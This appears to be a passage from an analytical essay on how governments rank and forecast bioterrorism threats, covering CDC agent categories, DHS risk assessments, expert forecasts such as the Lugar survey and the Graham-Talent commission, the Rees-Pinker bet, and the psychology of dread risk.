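The city can't decide which large program to buy by asking only which disasters are possible, just as officials can't use the one percent doctrine to decide which of two plots to deal with first. A biological release and a dam failure are both possible, so they rank equally by that test, even if the dam failure is ten times as likely and would kill as many people.

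Clarke says in the interview that his lists of top disasters are "in no particular order". His possible terrorist targets even include nursing homes, and the London Review of Books reasonably asked how many other priorities governments should shelve to prepare for the worst.

Some researchers have tried to rank possibilities without using probabilities. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), Hansson checks how serious each argument is by giving more weight to possible harms that are novel, have no limit in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. A new contagious pathogen would score higher than anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. These criteria are a sensible way to decide what to study first, but a disaster can meet all three and still be extremely unlikely.

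Shackle's degrees of surprise come closer to a usable ranking, because planners can put the less surprising disasters first. But planners would then be using surprise much as they would use probability, moving an attack down the list if they learned it would be far more surprising than they had thought.

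## Ranking threats by their consequences

Planners who can't estimate how likely each disaster is can still rank disasters by how many people each would kill. They may leave likelihood out, treat every threat as equally likely, or consider likelihood only after ranking the threats. The first two methods give the same ranking, because multiplying every threat's harm by the same probability doesn't change the order.

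Suppose the invented city faces attacks with three agents:

| Agent | Deaths in an attack | Chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Y | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Z | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

Ranking the threats by consequence gives the order X, Y, Z, and ranking them by expected loss reverses it. But the expected-loss ranking depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the annual chance of an attack with X were really 1 in 20,000, the expected deaths from X would be 50 a year, and X would come first on both lists.

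Neither list is enough to decide what the city should buy. Suppose $10 million a year could buy either a vaccine that prevents a tenth of the deaths from Z or hospital supplies that prevent half the deaths from Y. The vaccine would prevent 2 expected deaths a year and the supplies would prevent 5, so the city should buy the supplies, even though Y is second on both lists.

### The CDC's categories

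The best-known consequence ranking of biological agents comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which became the lead agency for public health planning against bioterrorism in 1999. That June it brought together infectious disease experts, intelligence specialists and law enforcement officials to decide which agents to prepare for first. Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, describe the four criteria they used:

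1. Public health impact, meaning illness and death.
2. The potential to reach large populations, including by spreading from person to person.
3. Public perception, meaning fear and possible civil disruption.
4. The need for special preparation, such as stockpiles or better diagnostic tests.

After the meeting, CDC staff turned the criteria into scores, usually from zero to three plus signs. An appendix, *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents* (2002), gives the rules. An agent that kills at least half of untreated patients gets three plus signs for death, and one that kills a fifth or fewer gets one. For public perception, the staff counted the newspaper headlines and broadcast titles that mentioned the disease over a year. More than 45 titles earned three plus signs, and fewer than five earned none. For preparation, an agent gets one plus sign if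 it requires stockpiled treatments, another if it requires better surveillance and education, and another if it requires better laboratory tests.

The staff then assigned each agent to a category based on an overall evaluation of its scores. Category A, the highest priority, contains smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia and viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Category B agents generally cause less illness and death, and Category C is for agents that could become threats later. Four of the diseases scored as follows:

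| Disease | Illness | Death | Production and dissemination | Person-to-person spread | Public perception | Special preparation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | + | ++ | + | +++ | +++ | +++ | A |
| Anthrax | ++ | +++ | +++ | 0 | +++ | +++ | A |
| Tularemia | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | +++ | A |
| Glanders | ++ | +++ | ++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | B |

Glanders scored higher than tularemia for death and the same for illness and spread. Tularemia scored higher only on media coverage and the need for preparation, yet it is in Category A and glanders is in Category B. The list's ranking of consequences therefore partly reflects what journalists were writing about in 1998 and 1999. Counting media coverage has some justification, since panic is a real harm, but it means that a wave of warnings about an agent could raise its score.

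None of the criteria measures the chance of an attack. The production score comes closest, because an attacker is more likely to succeed with an agent that is easy to make. But it doesn't measure whether anyone would choose that agent, and smallpox reached Category A with the lowest production score. Rotz and colleagues say they couldn't consider whether terrorists were more likely to use one agent than another, because they had no information about it. Some participants did see classified intelligence on suspected threats, which may have influenced the agents they picked. The group left out genetically engineered agents because nobody could predict their characteristics, which shows that a consequence ranking also needs information that planners may not have.

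The categories fail the probability test because a tenfold drop in the chance of a smallpox attack would leave smallpox in Category A. Rotz and colleagues accept that small attacks may be more likely than large ones, but argue that health agencies must prepare for the "still-possible large-scale incident". This is an argument from possibility, though they use it to set priorities within a preparedness program that Congress had already decided to fund.

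Later writers have sometimes mistaken the categories for a ranking of likelihood. *Recent Trends in Protective Textiles against Biological Threats*, a 2022 review, includes "the probability of use" among the CDC's criteria. A 2011 article for plastic surgeons, also titled *Bioterrorism*, makes the same mistake. A reader of either could conclude that the US government thinks a smallpox attack is more likely than a salmonella attack, which the CDC never said.

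The European Union's threat formula also has no term for the chance of an attack. According to *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists*, it multiplies a base score by scores for mortality, spread through the air and spread between people, then subtracts for available treatments and adds for ease of production. The base score takes account of the CDC's list, so agreement between the American and European rankings is weaker evidence than agreement between independent rankings would be.

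### Material threat determinations

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to buy drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* puts the program's initial funding at $5.6 billion over ten years. Before the health department can begin a purchase, the Department of Homeland Security must issue a material threat determination, a finding that an agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security. The first four determinations covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices, according to the Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*.

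DHS bases each determination on a material threat assessment. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), analysts imagine a "plausible, high-consequence" attack and estimate how many people it would expose. The health department then estimates how many of them would fall ill or die, which helps it decide what to buy and how much. The word "plausible" excludes far-fetched attacks but doesn't distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from 1 in 100,000.

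By December 2020, likelihood had a clearer role. According to a government web page titled *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, the department ranked agents by relative risk and modeled attacks with the highest-ranked ones. A large enough drop in an agent's probability could therefore remove it from the modeling. But if an attack became ten times less likely and its agent still ranked near the top, the modeled number of people exposed and the estimated number of doses needed would stay the same.

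### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The risk rankings come from a program that quantifies likelihood. A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years, and DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The contractor Battelle assessed 28 agents for it. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the method in detail.

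The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that engineers developed to study accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. Each stage of an attack is a fork, and each branch has a probability. The 2006 tree had 17 stages. The first was how often a group attempts attacks, and later stages covered its choice of target and agent, production, transport, and the authorities' opportunities to stop the attack. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path, then multiply the result by the number of deaths at the end of that path.

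Here is a much shorter tree with invented numbers. A group chooses a certain agent with probability 0.1, obtains it with probability 0.2, produces enough of it with probability 0.3, and evades the police with probability 0.5. The path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, this path adds 30 expected deaths per attempt. In the real assessment, a typical path had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more. One agent alone had 192,928 paths.

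Experts, most of whom worked for Battelle, supplied the probabilities by judgment. For each branch, they gave a best estimate and indicated how uncertain it was. The software turned these answers into ranges and drew 500 sets of probabilities from them. According to the National Academies, this step added work without changing the expected deaths, which depend only on the average of each range. Readers also had no easy way to see how much the ranking depended on the experts' guesses about which agent terrorists would choose. The experts assigned about 80 percent of the probability of being chosen to three of the 28 agents.

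DHS then divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents, so that the results summed to 1. These shares show which agents are worse than others, but not how bad any of them is. The review gives the example of a cheap alarm for biological agents that would cut expected deaths from each agent to a third but leave every number in the published ranking unchanged.

The same is true of probability. A tenfold drop in the chance of an anthrax attack would move anthrax down the ranking, but the same drop in the chance of every biological attack would leave the ranking unchanged. The assessment therefore passes the probability test for choosing between agents but not for setting the size of the biodefense budget. DHS replied that its customers, including the White House, had asked for relative risk, and that it could restore the absolute figures with "a push of a button".

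### Adversaries who adapt

DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected its faults, some of which were mathematical. For example, if terrorists who succeed once have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each further attack, they should carry out 10 attacks on average before the authorities stop them, but the assessment's formula gave 1.25. In a rebuttal, DHS (2008) admitted one error, which it said had no effect on the results, and accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model.

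The more important criticism is that the 2006 assessment treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities. Unlike storms, terrorists may change their plans when they see a new defense. They may also respond to new knowledge, but if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, its estimated deaths would rise while the estimated chance that terrorists would choose it stayed the same. The committee wanted that chance to be "an output of analysis, not an input", worked out from what terrorists want and what they know.

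In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown, who had served on the committee, and Cox give an example of how fixed chances can lead to bad decisions. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which would save 900,000 of them if the attacker used that plan, or split the budget, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used.

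If the attacker can learn nothing more before choosing, he picks B. Defending only against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for a split defense. The result changes if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B if it will, which has a 60 percent chance, and otherwise switches to A, which still has a 30 percent chance of success. Defending only against B again saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), or 576,000. The better defense therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which a fixed probability of attack does not account for.

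This is an argument for better probabilities. The committee said that probability theory was suited to the task, and Brown and Cox use expected lives throughout their example. When the defender can't tell what an attacker knows, they suggest considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defense whose highest expected loss across those sets is lowest.

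Five committee members made a weaker version of the case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that before September 11, experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of planes and of the World Trade Center, so the risk would have looked insignificant. But almost any attack looks unlikely when described in enough detail. An event tree adds up the probabilities of thousands of such paths, and the total can be large even if each probability is tiny.

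DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. That fairly answers the charge that it had ignored those aims, but those probabilities still wouldn't change when the government bought a new vaccine. DHS had a better objection to the committee's alternative models, in which terrorists choose the attack with the greatest expected damage. It called this "worst-case based planning" and said terrorists can't know which attack that is, since even the US government couldn't always predict the consequences after a decade of modeling.

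The committee largely accepted the description. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* says that under one of its models the defender must prepare for the worst possible set of attacks, and that "that is what good management does". Its models still use probabilities for whether an attack works, but the committee wanted to delete the first stage of DHS's event tree, which estimates how often terrorists make an attempt. Without that estimate, planners can compare the damage from different attacks but can't calculate expected deaths per year. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's complaint that DHS had hidden the size of the risk.

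### Later versions and current practice

DHS continued the program, producing a second assessment in 2008 and extending the approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2011 it had completed seven such reports. Researchers also developed methods that account for how opponents reason, such as adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*.

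Officials made limited use of the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004, and that they had directly informed 2 of its 12 response plans. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another 7, but couldn't document how. For 2 of the remaining 3, officials told GAO they hadn't known the assessments existed. In 2016 DHS indefinitely postponed written guidance on using the assessments. It was instead trying to estimate how much risk each of 102 programs could reduce, which is more useful for budgeting than a ranking of agents.

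Researchers and governments still use consequence rankings. The 2023 study *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019* chose its pathogens partly by whether they were in Category A. In the United States, ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats* lists the agents that the government's medical countermeasure planners treat as high priorities. An agent can qualify through a material threat determination or because the planners' leaders think it could threaten national health security. Glanders is now on the list alongside tularemia.

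### What a ranking can and can't settle

The main argument for ranking by consequence is that likelihoods are guesses. Doctors know roughly how many untreated smallpox patients die, but nobody has good data on how often terrorists would choose smallpox. However, the number of deaths in an attack is also uncertain. Danzig's planning figure for a gram of anthrax was at least a hundred times lower than the theoretical one. A range of probabilities works here, as it did for the city's preparedness program. If the annual chance of an attack with X is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, expected deaths from X are between 0.1 and 100 a year. X could therefore belong at either end of the city's list, so the city should investigate it first.

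Attackers can adapt, which is another reason to be careful with likelihoods. If the city protects itself well against Z, they may turn to Y, and last year's probabilities may no longer hold. This supports defenses that work against many agents. But attackers also care about what they can make and what they expect to work, so they won't necessarily turn to whatever would kill the most people.

The strongest practical reason for ranking threats by their consequences is that new vaccines can take years to develop, so a government that waits for signs of a particular plot may have nothing to give people when the attack comes. But the government still needs to estimate the probability of an attack, only over a longer period. A vaccine that protects the city for twenty years should be judged by the chance of an attack in those twenty years, which for Y is about 1 in 500.

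A ranking of agents also can't show how much to spend on biodefense in total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected in its comments on the DHS assessment that the assessment didn't indicate how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats, including natural disease. BioShield's $5.6 billion came to $560 million a year. At the city's limit of $10 million per death prevented, the program would have to prevent 56 expected deaths a year. If all of the money went to biological threats and the stockpile would save 50,000 people in a major attack, the program would break even at an annual attack probability of about 1 in 900.

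## "Not if but when" and dated forecasts

BioShield's break-even point of 1 in 900 is useful only to someone who can compare it with an estimated annual probability of an attack. Officials who warn of bioterrorism have often said instead that an attack is only a matter of time, usually with the phrase "not if but when".

Such warnings were common by 1999. That year The Times ran an article headed *Bioterrorism: It's Only a Question of Time*. According to Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*, speakers at a conference near Washington discussed whether a bioterrorist attack could occur in the United States, and their answer was "absolutely". US defense secretary William Cohen said in a PBS Frontline interview, *William S. Cohen*, that the danger was "the threat of today" as well as of tomorrow. In July 1999 he wrote a newspaper article in which hospitals became "warehouses for the dead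 and dying", a picture that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) described as lurid.

At Davos in January 2005, Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" at "some time in the next 10 years", according to Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*. The deadline makes his claim much easier to check than a prediction that an attack will happen eventually, which no number of years without an attack can disprove.

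### The arithmetic of "when"

Let p be the chance of an attack in any one year, and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of at least one attack in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as the years go by. People who say "not if but when" are therefore right, if p really is constant. But the wait may be very long:

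| Annual chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Passes 50 percent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 46 years |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 231 years |
| 0.01% (the invented city) | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 6,900 years |

"Not if but when" is equally true of all three rows, so it fails the probability test. If p drops tenfold, the wait becomes about ten times longer, but the phrase is still true. It is also true of many other disasters, such as an asteroid impact, which will certainly happen eventually. In April 2005 Leitenberg found five other dangers that people had announced within ten days as the worst facing nations, including nuclear terrorism, small arms and an asteroid impact.

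If p can change, "when" may not be true. Suppose p starts at 1.5 percent and falls by a twentieth every year, because defenses improve or terrorists lose interest. Then the chance that an attack ever happens is only about 26 percent. An eventual attack is certain only if the sum of the annual chances grows without limit over time, which it does if p falls slowly enough. With a chance of 1.5 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, an attack is still certain eventually, but the chance that one has happened would stay below 50 percent for many billions of years.

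Whether p is rising or falling is a factual question, and experts have misjudged similar trends. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009) traces official US counts of countries with offensive biological weapons programs, which went from four in 1972 to ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001. Nearly everyone described a steady increase. By 2008 the count was apparently down to six, and Leitenberg suspects that the earlier figures had been too high. These counts cover states, and the number of terrorists who could make a weapon may follow a different path. People who worry about AI expect p to rise, which would shorten the wait.

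"Not if but when" has a much stronger basis for pandemic influenza. There were three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, so planners can start from a rate of about 3 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic is 26 percent over ten years and passes 50 percent after 23. Leitenberg's 2005 monograph cites World Health Organization officials who called the next one "almost inevitable". A pandemic followed in 2009, although it was milder than they had feared and came from a different strain. There has been no mass-casualty bioterrorist attack, so planners have no comparable rate for one.

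A 14 percent chance in ten years is already a good reason to prepare, and anyone who believes that figure can give it instead of saying "not if but when." This weakens one possible defense of the phrase, that it stops officials from dismissing a danger just because it has never happened.

### Forecasts with deadlines

In August 1961, John F. Wharton wrote in the Saturday Review that, "barring a miracle", the United States "will be devastated by nuclear and CBR ...". Leitenberg put this early dated forecast at the head of his 2009 essay. It concerned war between states, so it has little bearing on terrorists, but it shows how confident a failed prediction can sound. The phrase "barring a miracle" also makes the forecast hard to disprove, since the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 could be counted as the miracle.

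The best-known expert survey is by Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, sent questions to 132 security experts and got answers from 85. The biological question asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The results were:

| Period | Median answer | Average answer | Range |
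|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 10% | 19.7% | 0 to 89% |
| Next 10 years | 20% | 32.6% | 0 to 100% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year question put the chance at 97 percent or more. The medians fit a constant annual chance of about 2 percent, which gives 10 percent in five years and a little under 20 percent in ten.

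Lugar also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, and wrote that the combined risk of any of these or a biological attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. Fox News reported a 50 percent chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), five times the median for a biological attack. A later writer quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) treated the figures as the chance of an attack on the United States, though the nuclear question had said "somewhere in the world" and the biological question had named no place.

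It isn't clear where the combined figures came from. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce them from the averages or medians. If the four kinds of attack are treated as independent, compounding the medians gives 48 percent for five years and 67 percent for ten, suspiciously close to the combined figures. But Lugar warned in the same paragraph that this method was invalid because the risks are linked. A group able and willing to use one of these weapons is more likely to use another, so the true combined risk would probably be lower.

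The survey has other weaknesses. Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued and said the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that the kind of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 percent of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably came from differences between the experts. Answers also bunched around 50 percent, which some people may choose when they have no idea.

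For a 2015 article in Science, *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, Crystal Boddie and colleagues ran a Delphi survey, a more structured method in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The experts still disagreed widely about the chance of a large-scale biological attack in the next ten years. That period ended in 2025 without a mass-casualty biological attack.

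The most prominent dated forecast came from a commission that Congress set up under two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The commission said that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). It repeated the forecast in January 2010 and said its members had made it unanimously (Graham-Talent WMD Commission, 2010). But the Arms Control Association reported that one member, Henry Sokolski, criticized the prediction soon after it appeared.

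The commission thought the attack was more likely to be biological than nuclear. If only those two kinds counted, its forecast implies a just over 25 percent chance of a biological attack in five years, or nearly 6 percent a year. That is about the highest steady rate of mass-fatality attacks consistent with the record since 1970, although the commission set no minimum number of deaths.

The forecast grew stronger as people repeated it. Graham left out the "unless" clause at the press conference, according to Kelemen (2008). A press release from the Belfer Center, where Graham had been a fellow, changed "more likely than not" to "likely". In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010), a critic attacked the commission for calling a bioterrorist attack "highly likely". The original wording required only a probability above 50 percent, less than "highly likely"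 implies.

### What a miss proves

Suppose a forecaster gives an attack a 60 percent chance and it doesn't happen. That outcome had a 40 percent chance even if the forecast was right, so it is weak evidence against the forecast. If five independent forecasts of 60 percent all fail, it is reasonable to conclude that the forecasts were too high, because that would happen only about 1 percent of the time if they were right.

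The median expert behind Lugar's five-year estimates gave a biological attack only a 10 percent chance, and so expected five years without one. A December post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless suggested that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the estimates to be valid.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, makes the point more exact. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If none of the predicted attacks occurred, the scores are:

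| Forecast | Stated chance | Chance of no attack if the forecast was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frist, ten years | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Lugar, any WMD, ten years | up to 70% | 30% | 0.49 |
| Graham-Talent, any WMD, five years | just over 50% | just under 50% | 0.25 |
| Lugar, biological average, ten years | 32.6% | 67% | 0.11 |
| Lugar, biological median, ten years | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |

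Only Frist's forecast is refuted outright, because he called the attack inevitable. The others look somewhat too high, but they can't be counted as separate failures because they cover much of the same decade, which passed without such an attack.

Booker and colleagues are harsher. They calculate the probability of twenty years without an attack implied by each expert's answer, and conclude that the vast majority of good forecasters would have answered below 10 percent on the five-year questions. That seems too strict. An expert who gave 10 percent for every five-year period would have put the chance of twenty years without an attack at about 66 percent. In their own illustration, which uses the nuclear question, combining the experts' answers with the absence of attacks lowered the average ten-year estimate only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent, which suggests that one decade without an attack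 should change people's minds only a little.

A good score doesn't prove much either. Someone who always answered "zero" would have scored perfectly on every row of the table. If the true chance were 14 percent a decade, that person would do worse in the long run than a forecaster who answered 14 percent, but it would take many decades to notice.

Scoring a forecast also requires people to agree on whether the event happened. According to the Times article, President Clinton expected an attack on a US city within five years. The anthrax letters of 2001 fell within that period, but they were far smaller than the catastrophe he was spending $2.8 billion to prepare for. Frist also didn't say how large his "bio-terror attack" would be. In 2013 someone mailed ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama, and that could count as one.

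The Graham-Talent forecast has the same problem with the term "weapon of mass destruction". The Register (2008) quoted the commission's report as covering only biological and nuclear weapons, while *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* added chemical and radiological ones. US criminal law also includes ordinary bombs. In April 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, so under the legal definition the forecast came true eight months before its deadline. Nobody on the commission had meant that kind of attack, and a threshold of, say, 1,000 deaths would have removed the doubt.

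### A million casualties by 2020

The astronomer Martin Rees seemed to have avoided these problems. In 2002 he staked $1,000 on the prediction that by 2020 bioterror or "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, would have "killed a million people" (quoted in Hennessy's View, *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*). On the Long Bets website he changed deaths to casualties, and a single event had to cause a million of them within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reproduces the terms, which named the health agencies whose figures would count and specified that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

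Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. The formula for risk over many years also applies to risk from many people. If a million people each had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 percent. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which the two wrote together, Pinker answered that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to make a superbug. He also thought that a specific kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon. Rees replied that a single success could be enough.

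Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. It would count toward the bet if it came from an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, but not if it was natural. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that this wasn't certain enough and postponed the decision.

In 2022 they agreed on how to settle the bet. According to the writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a lab leak was more likely than not. The rule came from a question that a user called Tamay wrote on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question resolved "No" in January 2025.

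Pinker won under the rule, but the result is very weak evidence of where the virus came from. Ridley, who thinks it leaked from a lab, complained that most of the agencies had taken no position, which counted in Pinker's favor. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6, and Rees thought the odds had moved the same way, so both bettors considered it more likely than not that the event Rees had bet on had happened. In *Betting men* (2024), Pinker defended the settlement on the grounds that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, and that their original terms were "too-vague-to-settle".

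The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025) puts the odds at 14,900 to 1 in favor of an accidental lab leak, while Pinker's probability of 0.6 amounts to odds of 1.5 to 1. The bet specified casualties and dates precisely but included no test for the cause, which turned out to matter most. Even if Rees had clearly won, we would have learned nothing about terrorists, because the bet counted both attacks and accidents.

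### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike asteroids, governments and terrorists respond to forecasts. If a warning persuades governments to stop an attack, the forecast turns out wrong because the warning worked. This is the best defense of the Graham-Talent commission, whose "unless" clause allowed for that outcome. Graham argued in his testimony that the world's "margin of safety" was shrinking despite the efforts made so far, and he called for urgent prevention. If the world had then acted, the absence of an attack by the end of 2013 would have been a success.

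Testing that defense would have required a forecast with two probabilities, such as a 55 percent chance of an attack without new measures and a 20 percent chance with them, along with a list of the measures. After 2013, people could then have checked which probability applied. The commission gave only the probability without new measures and didn't define decisive action in the forecast, so its defenders can claim that the world acted, while its critics can claim that there was little to prevent. The critics have a slightly stronger case, because in January 2010, a quarter of the way through the period, the commission was still telling the United States to urgently expand its work on vaccines, which suggests that it didn't think decisive action had taken place.

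Leitenberg thinks there was little to prevent. He points out in his 2009 essay that the commission itself accepted intelligence estimates of the "rudimentary nature" of terrorists' biological capabilities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried from 1990 to 1993 to grow the bacteria that cause botulism and anthrax, but never obtained a strain that could cause disease. Al-Qaeda also failed to get one before allied troops seized its facilities in December 2001, and Leitenberg found no public sign that it had tried again. The 2001 anthrax letters were far more sophisticated, but the FBI concluded that they came from a scientist with 27 years at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory. So Leitenberg objects when officials describe what an attack could do to a city like Providence and present that as the current threat. He calls this a vulnerability assessment, which shows how much harm an attack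 would do but not whether anyone could carry it out.

His most original charge is that the warnings made an attack more likely. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. The letter is good evidence that warnings gave one group the idea, but weaker evidence that they increased the danger much. The project failed, and believing that biological weapons were easy to make may have led the group to spend time on them that it could have spent on bombs.

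Leitenberg also compares bioterrorism, which had killed five Americans, with cancer, tobacco, obesity and hospital infections, which together killed about 1.5 million a year. By then the government had authorized $57 billion for biodefense since 2001. The comparison is a fair challenge to officials who called bioterrorism the greatest threat, but past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of rare, enormous attacks. Leitenberg also makes an undated forecast of his own, that because of the stream of warnings a mass-casualty attack "may well happen sooner rather than later", and he says the people who gave the warnings would deserve much of the blame. Neither outcome could count against his view, because he could treat a decade without an attack as evidence that they exaggerated and an attack as evidence that they caused it.

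Gregory Koblentz's 2011 article *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* divides terrorism analysts into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists, who reach different estimates from the same limited data. More forecasts of a mass-casualty attack won't settle their disagreement soon, because most decades will probably pass without one whoever is right. Forecasters could learn faster by making dated predictions about the earlier steps that Aum and al-Qaeda failed at. For example, they could predict whether investigators will find a terrorist group with a disease-causing strain of anthrax within five years.

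## Dread and the neglect of probability

Better forecasts are useful only if people respond to them. In experiments, people often pay almost as much to avoid a small chance of a frightening outcome as to avoid a large one. This could explain why a warning can persuade people without giving a probability, but it doesn't show whether the warning is right.

### Dread risk

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills them one at a time or in large numbers.

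The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. Dread risk is high for hazards that can kill many people at once, are usually fatal and frighten people at a gut level. Later studies added lack of control to this dimension. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 people recruited online in 2013. It found the same two dimensions, with dread more influential than before. Participants rated nuclear power about 28 percent riskier than motor vehicles, which kill far more people.

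The 30 items included neither terrorism nor epidemics, but a deliberately spread disease would probably score high on dread. It could kill many people at once, and they couldn't avoid it by skill, as a careful driver can avoid a crash. An attacker can also look for ways around their precautions. Because germs are invisible and symptoms may take days to appear, the disease would probably score high on unknown risk too, especially if someone had engineered the pathogen.

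A high dread score doesn't show that people ignore probability. Someone who dreads anthrax far more than car crashes could still worry much less about anthrax after learning that an attack was a tenth as likely as they had thought.

### Neglecting a probability or getting it wrong

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome is and barely respond to how likely it is. In his account, probability still affects people, but much less than it should.

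Neglecting probability is different from overestimating it. Suppose the annual chance of a release in the invented city is 1 in 10,000. One resident believes it is 1 in 100 and would pay $100 a year for protection. When she learns the real figure, she lowers her offer to $1. Her neighbor knows the real figure, also offers $100, and would still offer about $100 if the chance were 1 in a million. Only the neighbor is neglecting probability, so better information about the risk won't help him much.

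It is often hard to tell whether someone is neglecting probability or overestimating it. Sunstein cites a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues in which people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which would include terrorism. He thinks the word "terrorism" called up images that crowded out thoughts of probability. But the word may also have made a crash seem more likely, which would be overestimation.

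People also respond weakly to small probabilities when they aren't frightened. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same on average for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks, and few people have a sense of what 1 in a million means on its own. An experiment can therefore show that fear matters only if people respond even less to probability when the outcome is frightening.

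### Electric shocks and arsenic

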